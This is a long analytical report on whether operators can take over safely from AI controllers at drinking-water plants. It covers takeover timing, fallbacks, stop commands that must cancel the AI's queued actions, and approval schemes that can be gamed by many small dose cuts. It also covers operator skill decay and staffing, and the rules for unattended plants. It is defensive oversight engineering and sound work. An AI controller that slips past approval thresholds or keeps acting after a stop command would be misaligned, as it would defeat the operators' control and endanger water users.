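A right to override is a rule that lets the operator stop the AI. A working override control is a button or switch that stops it. A takeover means noticing a problem, understanding it, removing the AI from control and running the process safely without it. A utility can write the rule and test the button, but neither shows that a takeover would succeed. For example, if the river water needs 50 mg/L of coagulant, switching off the AI and leaving the dose at 25 mg/L does not make the water any safer.

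### The human-in-the-loop argument

People often say that AI control is safe because there is a human in the loop. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The person notices that something is wrong.
2. The person understands what is wrong.
3. There is time to act before anyone comes to harm.
4. The person has the authority to act.
5. The fallback works.

The takeover fails if any one of the five premises fails. If each premise held in 95% of emergencies and they were independent, all five would hold in only 77%. In practice, one event, such as a power cut, can knock out the alarms, the screens and the fallback together.

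Incident summaries from Scotland's drinking-water regulator, DWQR, show how the first two premises fail at plants with ordinary automation. At Alligin in August 2024, seven protective measures should have alerted staff and shut down the plant when a pump failed, but six didn't work properly. After maintenance, staff had left the chlorine shutdown settings too low, and a low-chlorine alarm stayed suppressed after a cleaning cycle had finished.

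The screen can look normal when something is wrong. DWQR's *Loch Calder WTW Loss of Ammonia Dosing* describes a monitor that froze at its last reading, 0.39 mg/L, the day before somebody accidentally left the ammonia feed valve shut. DWQR's *Marchbank WTW Loss of disinfection* describes a drop in chlorine levels in June 2025, when the control centre didn't call the site because its log showed contractors at work there.

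Operators who notice a problem may still misunderstand it. According to DWQR's *Lintrathen WTW Significant loss of control of treatment process*, staff discovered at 14:10 on 2 October 2023 that polymer dosing had stopped, and fixed it. The water didn't improve, because the plant had also lost its coagulant. The operator restored the coagulant at 15:45 by switching pumps. Finding one real fault probably made it harder to suspect a second. DWQR reports that at Glendevon a year later, an operator emptied very alkaline water into a tank that fed back to the plant's inlet, then took 45 minutes to work out why the pH was rising. By then both coagulation and disinfection had deteriorated.

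Operators may hesitate to stop the AI even where the rules let them. A night operator who expects to answer for every needless shutdown will wait for more evidence. So will one whose employer wants a sensor to confirm every odd noise, as Ayres, Bullen and May say some employers do. The design may also rule out intervention. *Human Factors Review of AI-Based Autonomous Operation in Nuclear Power Plants* (Han and Kim, 2026) describes the levels of automation in US nuclear guidance. At the highest level, staff can't normally disable the system and provide backup only "if necessary, feasible, and permitted". A water utility can avoid this problem with a rule that any operator may stop the AI without asking and explain later.

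### Alarms and explanations

Adding alarms doesn't necessarily help people notice a problem. Suppose a clogged turbidity meter sets off five alarms in ten minutes: the two raw-water meters disagree, the streaming current monitor shows too little coagulant, the AI leaves its tested range, the PLC switches to the fallback, and the fallback dose reaches a limit. If the operator needs three minutes to read and check each alarm, 15 minutes pass before anyone considers what is happening in the river. A single message could instead give the likely cause, the current dose and the next step.

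Staff can reasonably suppress some alarms, such as a low-chlorine alarm during cleaning, which is usually false. But the suppression has to end when the cleaning does, and the screen should list every alarm that is currently off. Alarms also have to reach somebody. The tank overflow Karl dealt with as a new operator triggered a high-level alarm, but nobody was watching the screen. He found out when a homeowner phoned about a roaring noise.

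Explanations are meant to help with the second premise. K-water's planned language-model explanations might do so, but an explanation can be accurate and still mislead. In the storm, the operator would read that the AI chose 25 mg/L because turbidity is 12 NTU. This would accurately describe the AI's reason, but it would reassure the operator while the AI was making an error. To catch the error, the operator needs evidence that the AI didn't use, such as the second meter's reading or the latest jar-test dose.

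Karl advises showing the source and date of every recommendation, separating verified procedures from the machine's own inferences, and making uncertainty visible. Dates would help with sensor readings too. At Loch Calder, a note that the ammonia reading hadn't changed since the previous day would have been more useful than a fluent paragraph. Han and Kim want designers to check whether explanations improve operators' performance, because people can trust an opaque system too much or too little. This advice is sensible, but neither source tested a display on operators.

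### How long a takeover takes

A takeover succeeds only if

detection + diagnosis + action + process delay < time to harm

Process delay is the time between correcting a setting and getting good water at the point that matters. In water treatment, it is often the largest part of the total recovery time.

Suppose a plant makes 10,000 cubic metres of water a day and stores 2,500 cubic metres of treated water, which is six hours' supply. Water takes three hours to travel from the dosing point to the outlet of the settling basin. At midnight the river turns muddy, silt clogs the turbidity meter, and the AI starts to underdose. The settled-water alarm sounds at 3 a.m., when the first underdosed water reaches the outlet.

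By then, all the water between the dosing point and the outlet, 3 × 417 = 1,250 cubic metres, has had too little coagulant, and a new dose at the inlet will not treat it. If the filters can hold back the extra particles for three hours, poorly treated water starts to get through at 6 a.m., so the time to harm is six hours.

| Response | Detection | Diagnosis | Action | Process delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
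| Settled-water alarm, then a corrected dose | 3 h | 1 h | 1 h | 3 h | 8 h |
| The same with a perfect operator | 3 h | 0 | 0 | 3 h | 6 h |
| Second raw-water meter, then a corrected dose | 0.25 h | 1 h | 1 h | 3 h | 5.25 h |
| Settled-water alarm, then a remote shutdown | 3 h | 1 h | 0 | 0 | 4 h |

The second row matters most. Even an operator who diagnosed the fault and corrected the dose instantly would have no margin, so training cannot make that alarm sufficient. An earlier measurement, or a response that doesn't have to wait for the basins to clear, can provide the margin.

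An hour is a realistic time for staff to reach the plant. According to DWQR, a team leader first checked the water quality remotely at 22:05 during a night-time incident at Roberton. The team leader checked again at 22:23, saw turbidity rising and sent an operator, who arrived at 23:00. Turbidity from all six filters went above 2 NTU, twice the legal limit.

### What a shutdown buys

Shutting down keeps the bad water in the basins from reaching the filters while the town uses its stored supply. That supply lasts six hours, but the operator has only three hours to find the fault and choose a new dose. The other three hours must be kept for the restart, when correctly dosed water crosses the basins and the plant sends the 1,250 cubic metres of bad water ahead of it to waste.

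Even three hours is optimistic. If the town keeps 1,000 cubic metres back for fighting fires, the other 1,500 last 3.6 hours, which leaves the operator 36 minutes, about as long as one set of jar tests takes. At breakfast time, when demand is one and a half times the average, the 1,500 cubic metres last only 2.4 hours, and the town has to draw on its fire reserve however fast the operator works. Real basins also mix the water, so some of the underdosed water comes out late and the plant has to waste more than 1,250 cubic metres.

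A utility can do this calculation for its own plant before it buys an AI. If the result is negative, human takeover can't be the main protection, and the plant needs earlier detection, an automatic shutdown or a bigger tank.

### Choosing a fallback

| Fallback | Where it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last setting | The AI's computer freezes on a calm day | The last dose was wrong, or the river changes |
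| Return to older automation | Its sensors work and staff have kept it tuned | It reads the same clogged meter, or nobody has run it for a year |
| Run manually | Changes are slow and enough staff are on site | There are more tasks than people |
| Shut down | Storage outlasts the repair and the restart | The town needs the water, or the restart goes wrong |

No single fallback suits every fault, but the PLC can select one if engineers have assigned a fallback to each alarm in advance.

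Older automation decays if nobody relies on it, though it is the most tempting fallback because it is already installed. Operators at the main water plant in Richmond, Virginia, told investigators that the raw-water flow meters had been inaccurate for years and differed from other measurements by up to 50%, so they adjusted the chemical feeds by hand. An AI that learned to work around such meters could mask the problem until the plant had to run without the AI.

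Shutting down a treatment plant creates a risk when it restarts. DWQR's *Clatto WTW Loss of Control of Treatment Process* describes a planned shutdown in February 2023 in which a repair crew closed a valve on the alum line. Nobody told the operators, and the plant ran without alum for about an hour after it restarted.

### Smooth transfer and stop commands

Switching controllers can itself upset the process. Suppose the AI has been running the pump in the chlorine loop (Kp = 50, Ki = 2) at 20 mL/min above its normal rate, with the residual 0.1 mg/L below the PID controller's setpoint. If the PID controller has been calculating in the background for ten hours, its integral term has grown to 2 × 0.1 × 600 = 120 mL/min, because its output wasn't controlling the pump and couldn't correct the error. The proportional term adds another 5 mL/min. When the operator switches to the PID controller,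 the extra chlorine flow immediately jumps from 20 to 125 mL/min.

Engineers prevent this with smooth, or "bumpless", transfer. Before the switch, they set the integral term to

I = u − Kp·e

where u is the pump's present output. Here that is 20 − 50 × 0.1 = 15, so the PID controller starts at 20 mL/min and adjusts from there. The same method can do harm when the AI's output is the problem. In the storm, it would carry the wrong dose of 25 mg/L smoothly into the fallback. A bump up to the prepared storm dose is what the water needs.

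A stop command has to cover actions the AI has already scheduled, as well as what it is doing now (Water Online, *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*, 2026). Suppose that at 2 p.m. the AI schedules a dose cut for 2:30, a filter wash for 3:00 and a pump shutdown for 4:00, when electricity prices rise. The operator presses stop at 2:10. If the button only prevents new decisions, the dose will still fall at 2:30, while the operator is busy with something else.

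A complete stop would work in this order:

1. The PLC refuses all further commands from the AI's account.
2. It deletes the AI's queued commands and rejects any that arrive late, using the time at which the AI issued them.
3. It brings half-finished sequences, such as a filter wash, to a safe end.
4. The screen lists what the PLC cancelled and what is still running.
5. The AI stays off until a person restores it.

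Ordinary automation has already caused the kind of trouble that the fourth step should reveal. At Roberton, one coagulant pump was in manual and another was in automatic but not dosing. The automatic pump restarted by itself, and the two together overdosed the water. DWQR says that a power failure at Afton in December 2020 switched a chemical transfer from automatic to manual. The standby operator switched it back, but the transfer didn't start as expected. Staff need to see what each pump is doing as well as which mode it is in.

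### Richmond, January 2025

The best-documented failed takeover at a water plant did not involve AI. At about 5:45 a.m. on 6 January 2025, a winter storm cut the main power feed to the Richmond plant, and an automatic switch failed to connect the second feed. *Comprehensive Waterworks Evaluation and Cost Estimate* (2025), a review by SEH, an engineering firm hired by Virginia's health department, describes several assumptions that proved wrong.

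The pumps stopped, but water kept flowing by gravity through the filters into an underground tank. SEH estimates that the tank overflows in less than three minutes. Valves below the filters should have closed on battery power, but the batteries were too old and failed almost at once. The battery failure also cut off the SCADA readings that would have shown operators that the valves were still open.

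Operators noticed the flooding within five minutes but couldn't safely reach the valves, which are on the lowest level. They followed the plant's emergency checklist exactly, but it only covered starting portable pumps, which could remove about 5 million US gallons a day while 60 million were coming in. Closing most of the 19 open gates upstream by hand took at least half an hour. Only qualified electrical staff could start the generators, and none were on site. The electrical supervisor arrived after about 45 minutes and needed another 35 to restore the power, by which time the water had ruined essential equipment.

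Full production took 66 hours to return, but the city's stored water lasted less than 12 hours, partly because half of the main reservoir was out of use for roof repairs. That half would have added only 13 or 14 hours.

Investigators disagreed about the staff's role. The Richmonder's *State health officials say Richmond water crisis was ‘completely avoidable’* quotes an early state notice saying that the operators "could not or did not" switch the power by hand. The City of Richmond (2025), summarising a separate review by the engineering firm HNTB, lists inadequate staffing and training among the underlying causes. SEH concluded that the staff could not have saved the equipment after the valves failed. Even with an electrician on site, restoring power would have taken at least 50 minutes.

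SEH's conclusion about that morning is more convincing because SEH compared the time each action needed with the time available. The Richmonder's *Final water report released; city estimates the crisis will cost $5 million* reports that HNTB also judged quick manual operation of the valves impractical. The crisis could still have been avoided in the months before. Nobody had tested the batteries, even though power failures in the same backup system appear to have flooded the basement in 2021 and 2022.

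Richmond's operators also had more manual practice than staff at an AI-run plant are likely to have. They set pump speeds and chemical feeds by hand every day, and SEH recommended more automation, partly to free them for other tasks. But they had practiced keeping a running plant steady, and in the emergency they needed to close 22 valves in three minutes.

During the recovery, somebody switched off the pumps that carry away dirty wash water, probably to protect them, and didn't tell the operators. When the operators washed the filters, the basement flooded again. A remote pumping station also kept running after the plant stopped, and drained the chlorine contact tanks without anyone noticing. The station was outside the SCADA system, so a stop command sent through SCADA would not have reached it.

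### Arkansas City and Braham

Manual operation worked in Arkansas City, Kansas, after ransomware hit the water plant's main server on 22 September 2024. The City of Arkansas City (2024) announced that the plant had switched to manual operation as a precaution, with no interruption to the supply. *Arkansas City Water Treatment Facility Returns to Regular Operations* (City of Arkansas City, 2024) reports that regular operation resumed on 18 December, 87 days after the attack.

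The city needed staff at the plant around the clock, overtime, and help from retired and outside operators. Keeping one post filled all week takes 168 hours, more than four full-time jobs. The city lists $163,751 for new equipment, software, lawyers and investigators, separately from the extra labour. The retired operators presumably knew how to run a plant with less automation, and a utility that has used AI for 20 years may have no such people to call.

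Smaller towns have fewer staff who can take over. In July 2026, hackers disrupted water controls in more than 30 Minnesota communities, including Braham, a city of about 1,700. The University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) reports that Braham then disconnected its plant from the internet and ran it manually with a two-person public works department. Anyone changing the treatment then had to be inside the building.

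Braham got through the attack itself largely because of its water tower. Fortune (2026) reports that the city asked residents to use less water for a few hours while the tower was its only supply. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* reports that staff restarted the plant in 90 minutes and that the tower usually holds enough water for two days. That storage put Braham's two staff in a much stronger position than Richmond's larger staff, who had half a day's supply.

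An AI-run plant would also need staff who can take over, so the Richmond failure and the Arkansas City attack are relevant evidence even though neither involved AI control.

### The record at AI-run plants

No published account seems to describe staff taking over from a learned controller that was endangering a town's water. The nearest evidence is the first ENEOS Materials test, in which staff did not need to take over manually.

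This is weak reassurance, because operators at some water plants may remove the AI quite often without anyone outside the company hearing about it. A regulator publishes Scotland's failures, but most accounts of AI-run plants come from their suppliers and owners.

### Should people approve the AI's actions?

One way to avoid emergency takeovers is to require the AI to get permission before it acts. Karl holds that AI may recommend, but that the operator "investigates, judges, and decides". In Water Online's *Human-AI Integration Is Redefining Digital Water Management Operations*, the supplier Xylem Vue takes a milder position, that the system should define which critical decisions a person must validate. Requiring approval lets the operator stop a bad dose before it reaches the water and consider facts that the AI lacks, such as a repair crew working on the alum line. Coagulation is slow,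 so waiting 15 minutes for an answer usually does little harm.

Critics say that approval is either too slow or soon becomes automatic, with operators accepting requests without checking them. If the AI requests a dose change every five minutes and each approval takes a minute, approvals will take nearly five hours a day. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, the operator will see one about every 35 days, after accepting thousands of safe ones. Han and Kim expect people to become more likely to accept the machine's answer too readily as AI takes over from direct operation. If a request to raise the dose comes on a stormy night when nobody is at the plant, the dose stays too low until somebody answers.

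Supporters can reply that only consequential actions need approval, such as restarting the plant, bypassing an alarm or cutting the dose by more than 20%. An operator who gets three such requests a week has time to think about each one. This meets most of the objection, but "consequential" is hard to define. Thirty successive cuts of 1% reduce the dose by 26%, yet none reaches the threshold. To catch this, the utility would have to measure each change from the last dose a person approved.

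The critics' best answer is that rare approval requests tend to come in unusual conditions, to an operator who hasn't been following the plant and gets most of their information from the system making the request. Approving is then the easy option. Approval works only if the operator has independent evidence and enough time to examine it, and operators need the same two things to take over.

A water plant would probably do better to let the AI act at once when it adds protection, for example by diverting cloudy water from a filter to waste or raising the coagulant dose within a tested range. That range needs a maximum, because the overdose at Roberton also pushed turbidity past the limit. The AI should get a person's approval before it removes protection. If nobody answers within the time limit calculated for that plant, the request should lapse and the plant should switch to its fallback.

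## Practice, simulators and staffing that keep operators able to take over

Operators can take over from the AI only if they can still do the job it normally does. A utility can schedule practice for them, but how much they need is uncertain. In the experiments closest to water treatment, psychologists at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany study skill decay using WaTrSim, a simulated wastewater plant.

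### The WaTrSim experiments

For *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, Frank and Kluge (2018) taught 240 engineering students to start up the simulated plant and analysed the results of 226. The start-up has 13 steps, such as opening a valve to 500 litres an hour, waiting until a tank holds 200 litres and then opening the next valve. Students had to finish in three or four minutes while checking the level of another tank every 50 seconds.

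One group of 80 learned the steps in a fixed order. Another 80 learned a branching version, in which the last steps depended on a temperature. The other 80 had to run two sequences at once. Everyone trained for two hours in the first week and tried again without help in the third. In the second week, three-quarters of the students had one of these half-hour refreshers:

- Practice meant starting the plant four times, with the manual at hand.
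- A skill test gave the student one chance to start it, after a story about a small town whose water supply depended on the result.
- Rehearsal meant exercises such as putting the steps in order, without running the plant.

The score was the volume of purified gas that the plant produced, in litres.

| Task | Best attempt in training | Week 3, no refresher | Week 3, practice | Week 3, skill test | Week 3, rehearsal |
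|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | About 330–360 | 83 | 207 | 135 | 113 |
| Branching | About 350–410 | 19 | 106 | 160 | 1 |
| Two sequences at once | About 435–490 | 44 | 294 | 159 | 157 |

On the fixed-order task, students without a refresher made 11% of the possible mistakes in training and 53% in week three, while those who practised went from 20% to 26%. Mistakes are a fairer measure of forgetting than output. Students without a refresher lost between 75% and 95% of their output in two weeks, but this overstates how much they forgot, because it compares their best attempt in training with their first attempt afterwards, and because missing one late step can reduce the output to nothing.

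Across the three tasks, practice prevented more mistakes than the skill test did. Frank and Kluge still lean towards the skill test because it takes less time. At a waterworks, where a mistake can affect customers, the extra minutes of practice seem worthwhile. The branching task's results are the most worrying, because the refreshers taken together didn't significantly improve output or reduce mistakes on that task. Handling a fault at a water plant is also a branching task, since the right dose depends on which meter is wrong.

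In *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019) tested 76 more students on the fixed-order start-up. Before the final test, half of them gave a mock job interview and counted backwards in 17s in front of an unfriendly panel. Among the unstressed students, output on the first attempt fell from 360 litres to 127 without a refresher and to 257 with one. Stress didn't reduce output, but stressed students missed more of the tank checks. An operator under pressure might similarly correct the coagulant dose but forget that two filters need washing.

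By the third attempt, the students without a refresher had caught up. Scores on a written test at the end also did not differ significantly between students with and without a refresher. The five attempts just before the test may have refreshed everyone's memory, but the result is still a reason not to rely on written exams to show that operators can run a plant.

### What students and short gaps leave open

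The students were novices with two hours of training, so they probably forgot faster than operators with ten years at a plant would. But an operator whose AI works well may go far longer than two weeks without choosing a dose.

The best test on people learning the actual job comes from the chemical industry. Vogel, Gabriel and Kluge (2025), in *Durch Auffrischung zum Kompetenzerhalt!*, trained apprentices at the German company Merck in a virtual-reality copy of a chemical plant. In one exercise, a vessel overheated and the apprentice had two minutes to prevent an explosion. About six weeks after the training, the 11 apprentices who had repeated the exercise midway through that period solved it in 16 seconds on average, compared with 38 seconds for the 13 who hadn't. Times in the second group varied widely, so a few very slow apprentices may account for much of the gap, but slow responses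 are the ones that cause accidents. The refresher used the same emergency as the test, so the study provides little evidence about how apprentices would handle faults they hadn't rehearsed.

Evidence on longer gaps comes mostly from medicine. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a review, reports that emergency airway and defibrillation skills decline four to six months after training, but that evidence on how far they decline is inconsistent. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* estimates that after a year, beginners kept 76% of their gain in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors. Practice every three months is therefore a sensible starting guess for water operators. A utility can adjust the interval once it has records of how its own staff perform.

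### Four ways to practise

| Method | Skills it mainly keeps | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled manual running | Manual execution, awareness of the plant's state | A mistake reaches customers |
| Simulator sessions | Fault diagnosis, handling storms | Expensive, and a poor simulator teaches wrong responses |
| Predicting the dose before seeing the AI's | Knowledge of the plant, judging when to trust the AI | Operators may just write down yesterday's dose |
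| Fault drills | Fault diagnosis, judging when to trust the AI | Somebody forgets to undo the fault |

Practising manual control on a live drinking water supply is hazardous. A utility can reduce the risk by choosing a calm day, running a jar test first, having a second operator watch and leaving every interlock active. The AI can stay in shadow mode and raise an alarm if the operator's dose differs from its own by more than 20%. But operators who practise only on calm days will still be unprepared for a flood.

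Simulators let operators practise for floods safely. *Using Simulators to Innovate Operator Training* describes a simulator with the same control points as the wastewater plant it models in San Mateo, California. The operators were to train on it before the plant switched to a new treatment process, and engineers could use it to work out how to handle peak flows. A simulator has to respond as the plant would, or it may teach operators the wrong response. The learned simulator of the Avedøre plant, for example, could teach them to cut the air just when the bacteria needed it.

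Predicting the dose is the cheapest method of practice. Once a shift, the operator checks the river and the instruments and writes down a dose before the screen shows the AI's choice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites work by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who found that making people think before they accept an AI's answer can reduce overreliance. Operators should use a jar test to find out which dose was closer to the right one. If they compare their doses only with the AI's, they will learn to imitate it, including its mistakes.

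In a fault drill, a technician can feed a false turbidity reading to the operator's screen while the AI and the interlocks still receive the real signal. The operator has to notice that the reading is wrong and explain what to do. Drills should vary, because the pilots Casner and colleagues tested seemed to gain little from rehearsing the same few failures. A utility that blocks sample pipes to test its protection can also use some of those tests as drills.

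### Minimum practice in nuclear power and aviation

As of August 2026, the US Code of Federal Regulations requires an operator at a nuclear power station to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who works fewer must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision, including a complete tour of the plant, before returning to duty. Training runs in cycles of no more than two years, and each operator must pass a written exam and an annual operating test.

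The standard programme lists 27 exercises. Operators do 12 every year, including a loss of electrical power, and the rest every two years, including a failed instrument and a malfunction of automatic control. They may do the exercises on a simulator if it behaves like their plant and has a similar control layout. The regulator can approve a different programme if the station derives it from a systematic study of the job.

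Aviation guidance relies more on judgement. *Flightpath Management* (2022), the US aviation regulator FAA's advice to airlines, notes that pilots usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing. It encourages airlines to let pilots sometimes fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, with different parts of the automation switched off. The captain decides when, after considering weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports the number.

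A waterworks could set fixed minimums for practice with predictions, jar tests and simulated faults, which pose little risk to customers. Live manual running should be left to the operator's discretion, because a quota could tempt somebody to switch off the AI when conditions are poor, just to meet the target before the quarter ends.

The utility should count the decisions operators make instead of the hours they work, because an operator at an AI-run plant can work every shift for a year without choosing a chemical dose. Copying the nuclear minimum of seven shifts would therefore achieve little.

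### A small utility without a simulator

The nuclear rules are lighter for small research reactors, whose operators need only four hours on duty each quarter, and six supervised hours to return if they fall short. The rules also let staff rehearse an emergency at the control panel by discussing each action without touching the controls, which any town can afford to do. But talking through a procedure resembles the rehearsal refresher, after which students produced almost nothing on the branching task, so the crew should also carry out some steps by hand, such as closing the valve they have just discussed.

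Jar tests can replace some simulator training. An operator can stir silt into river water and find the right coagulant dose for it, and a colleague can hand over a false turbidity reading to see whether the operator checks it. Mistakes don't affect the drinking water supply. But the beakers can't reproduce the delays in a full-scale plant, so the operator won't learn how long to wait before changing the dose again.

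Practice is more useful when it is scheduled shortly before operators are likely to need it. The WaTrSim students recovered within three attempts, so an operator who runs three muddy-water jar tests in the week before the spring melt may regain much of the skill that has faded since the previous year. Some practice should still continue all year, because faults can come without warning.

Operators at a small utility may also be able to learn remotely. *Effect of repeat refresher courses on neonatal resuscitation skill decay* found no significant difference in later skill loss between students who refreshed their skills by video and students who refreshed them in person. This supports an inexpensive trial in which an experienced operator in another town coaches by video, though it doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good.

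### A practice budget for eight operators

Suppose a plant has eight operators, each working 225 eight-hour shifts a year. They can make predictions, do jar tests and run the plant manually during normal shifts. Drills, courses and watching a colleague's manual shift require extra paid hours, because someone still has to do the plant's other work.

| Practice | Hours per operator | Hours for all eight | Extra paid hours |
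|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the dose, 5 minutes every shift | 19 | 150 | 0 |
| Jar test, 35 minutes in each of 45 working weeks | 26 | 210 | 0 |
| Fault drill, 2 hours each quarter | 8 | 64 | 64 |
| Simulator course, one day a year | 8 | 64 | 64 |
| Manual running, one shift each quarter | 32 | 256 | 0 |
| Watching a colleague's manual shift | 32 | 256 | 256 |
| Total | 125 | 1,000 | 384 |

Practice takes about 7% of each operator's working time. The plant runs manually for 32 of the year's 1,095 shifts, or 3%.

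US operators earned a median of $28.01 an hour in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Water and Wastewater Treatment Plant and System Operators*. At time and a half, 384 hours cost about $16,100. Vogel and colleagues found that outside providers charge roughly $800 a session for refresher training, which adds $6,400 for eight people and brings the total to about $22,500 a year.

That is half of the $45,000 that an average K-water plant was expected to save on chemicals, or about a seventh of its total expected savings. A small plant saves less. If AI cut its chemical costs by 13%, it would have to spend about $173,000 a year on chemicals for the savings to cover the cost of the practice. A utility that can't afford this could drop the simulator course and the manual shifts. The remaining predictions, jar tests and drills need only 64 extra hours, or about $2,700, and they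 cover the diagnosis and judgement that airline pilots had the most trouble with.

Practicing for 26 hours a year is enough to maintain skills but not to build them. Schott estimates that becoming good at jar testing takes 100 hours, which would take a new operator nearly four years at that rate. Trainees therefore need a concentrated block of practice when they start.

### Retirements and new operators

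The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 132,400 water and wastewater operators in the United States in 2024 and projects that the number will fall by 7% by 2034, partly because of automation. It still expects about 10,700 openings a year, all to replace people who retire or change occupation. These figures show steady turnover but don't measure how many posts utilities cannot fill.

The openings amount to about 8% of the workforce each year. At that rate, if everyone were equally likely to leave, only three or four of the eight operators would still be there after ten years. Most of the staff would then never have run the plant without AI, so the practice programme would have to teach them skills that their predecessors had learned on the job.

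The Bureau says that trainees learn by watching an experienced operator and doing routine tasks. A learned controller removes some of those tasks, so trainees get less practice. A utility could have each trainee set doses under supervision for a whole spring, with the AI in shadow mode. It could also hire replacements early, so that they overlap with the operators who are leaving. If a plant of eight loses someone about every 18 months, a six-month overlap would cost around $19,000 a year in wages.

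Operators might eventually learn partly from automatic controllers. *Shadow operator* (2023) describes simulator training for air-separation plants that is built around a model predictive controller. Skilled operators normally act as instructors in this industry. Such training would help a plant whose best instructor has retired, but trainees also need to see cases that the controller gets wrong.

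### Remote and shared operators

Small towns have particular trouble hiring operators. Median pay for water operators was $58,260 in 2024, compared with $75,190 for stationary engineers and boiler operators, who do similar work, and $103,600 for the group that includes power plant operators. One answer is for several towns to share an operator, who watches their plants remotely and drives out when needed.

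Sharing an operator among towns can build skill, because an operator who covers three rivers sees about three times as many muddy-water events as one who covers a single river, though they know each plant in less detail. But one storm can hit all three rivers. If each takeover takes two hours, including the drive, the third town gets a corrected dose after six hours, and the treated water may need another three to cross the settling basin. That would be three hours too late for the plant in the earlier example, which had six hours before harm. Towns that share an operator should therefore count how many plants could need help at once, and give each plant enough storage or an automatic shutdown to cover the wait.

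### AI control and understaffed plants

Supporters of AI control can reasonably argue that many towns don't have a skilled operator on every shift. If a town has two operators who each work 40 hours a week at different times, the plant is empty for 88 of the week's 168 hours. If the river turns muddy ten times a year, about five of those events begin when nobody is there, and the old controls may hold the wrong dose until morning. An AI that handled nine in ten of these correctly would leave about one mishandled event every two years. Refusing AI because it sometimes fails would make that town's water less safe.

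The comparison is fair only if the AI adds to the town's existing protection. The operator shortage that justified installing the AI also leaves the plant empty at night, so no one is there to take over when the AI fails. The plant still needs independent sensors, an automatic shutdown and a stored supply like Braham's.

The argument also doesn't justify cutting jobs at a plant that is fully staffed. Keeping one person on duty all year takes 8,760 hours. Eight operators work 14,400 hours, which leaves enough time for maintenance, illness and practice. Five work 9,000, which leaves 240, and the extra paid hours in the practice budget for five people would use all of them. No hours would be left to cover for a sick colleague or to respond to an emergency that needs two people. With four operators, some shifts would have nobody on duty.

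Cutting those three jobs would save about $175,000 a year in wages, nearly four times the $45,000 saved on chemicals, and a council looking for savings will notice that. If the business case for an AI depends on having fewer operators, the utility should repeat its takeover calculation with the smaller crew before it buys the software. The calculation should include a night when one of those operators is ill.

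## What laws, standards and official guidance require

Some regulators restrict how long a water treatment plant can run unattended, so a council that wants a smaller crew may need permission. Most of these rules are older than machine-learning controllers. They cover alarms, storage and staffing, but not how software chooses a chemical dose. Newer AI laws cover only some of what these rules leave out.

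### Rules for unattended plants

The best-known American rules come from a board of ten US states and the province of Ontario, whose guidance engineers call the Ten States Standards. The Great Lakes–Upper Mississippi River Board's *Recommended Standards for Water Works* (2012) calls for full-time operators at packaged plants that treat river or lake water, unless the state has approved an automation plan. A separate policy on unattended surface-water plants sets out what such a plan needs:

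1. The utility submits an engineering report that identifies every critical feature the system will monitor or operate, and the conditions that will shut the plant down.
2. Every major alarm shuts the plant down automatically, and the plant may not restart itself afterwards.
3. Staff can operate all equipment and every process manually.
4. The plant completes a demonstration of six months or more with a certified operator on duty. Staff challenge-test each critical component, and the final plan has to deal with every problem and alarm that came up.
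5. From then on, a certified operator is always on standby, with remote control of the plant and within a "reasonable response time" of it. An operator visits every day, and staff check the communication and control systems every week.
6. The plant stores enough treated water to meet demand, and to give chlorine time to work, whenever production stops.

The ban on automatic restarts looks especially sensible after North Battleford, where the danger began with a restart that seemed to have gone well.

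The policy isn't law by itself. The board's member states have different statutes, so each adapts the standards as a guide, according to the Minnesota Department of Health's *10 States Standards*. The department lists a 2022 edition as current, but states don't all use the same one. New York's health regulations still included the 2012 edition as an appendix in March 2024, according to New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Recommended Standards for Water Works, 2012 Edition*. Wyoming, which isn't a member, wrote parts of the 2018 edition into its own rules, according to the Wyoming Environmental Quality Council's *Statement of Principal Reasons for Adoption*. The six points above follow the 2012 edition, so an engineer should check them against the edition that applies locally.

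Wisconsin's binding rule, *Unattended water treatment plant operation* (Wisconsin Administrative Code, section NR 810.21, as of August 2024), allows a utility to run a plant remotely or through on-site SCADA if the distribution system stores enough water to last while staff respond to a problem and fix it. An engineering analysis must show how much storage is enough. A plant that treats for acute contaminants, which can make people ill quickly, needs alarms for events such as pump failure, flooding, power failure and a chemical feed outside its desired range. It also needs manual override of every function, a daily visit, standby operators and battery power for the controls.

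Before a Wisconsin utility asks the state to let it run a surface water plant unattended, it must also run the plant under SCADA for six months. It sends the state a list of the alarms from that period with its request. If the utility later installs an AI, it can also use the list as a baseline for alarm counts.

### How the older rules fit a learned controller

Several of these clauses work for any controller because they don't depend on how it chooses a dose. The storage clause requires the utility to do a calculation similar to the takeover calculation. The takeover calculation can also set a number for the "reasonable response time" that the board leaves undefined. Challenge tests provide evidence about independent protection that an AI's own record can't.

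The main gap is that the rules apply when people leave the plant, but not when software takes over choosing the dose. A utility with an operator on every shift could install a learned controller without an automation plan, even if its operators haven't chosen a dose for a year. Other permits may still apply, but this policy wouldn't require the utility to show that its operators can take over.

The demonstration also can't show what happens when the operator is asleep half an hour away, because a certified operator is on duty throughout. A utility could simulate this in some drills by having the on-duty operator use only the remote screen and wait as long as the drive would take before touching any equipment.

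A six-month demonstration with no dangerous failures is too short to rule out one every few months, according to the rule of three. Continued learning makes the problem worse. If the AI updates itself weekly, 26 versions will have run the plant by the end of the demonstration, and the state will be approving a version that has run for only a week. Neither the 2012 policy nor the Wisconsin section requires new approval when the software changes.

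The weekly checks might not reveal such a change either. An AI that learned to dose incorrectly from a stuck turbidity meter could still send and receive signals perfectly. Staff could detect the change with little effort by giving a copy of the AI the same 20 sets of old readings every week, including a few from floods, and checking whether its doses have changed.

Like any fixed limit, Wisconsin's alarm for a chemical feed outside its desired range does not detect a dose that is in range but wrong for the water. The requirement for manual control applies mainly to equipment, so a plant can meet it with working valves and switches that nobody on the current staff has used.

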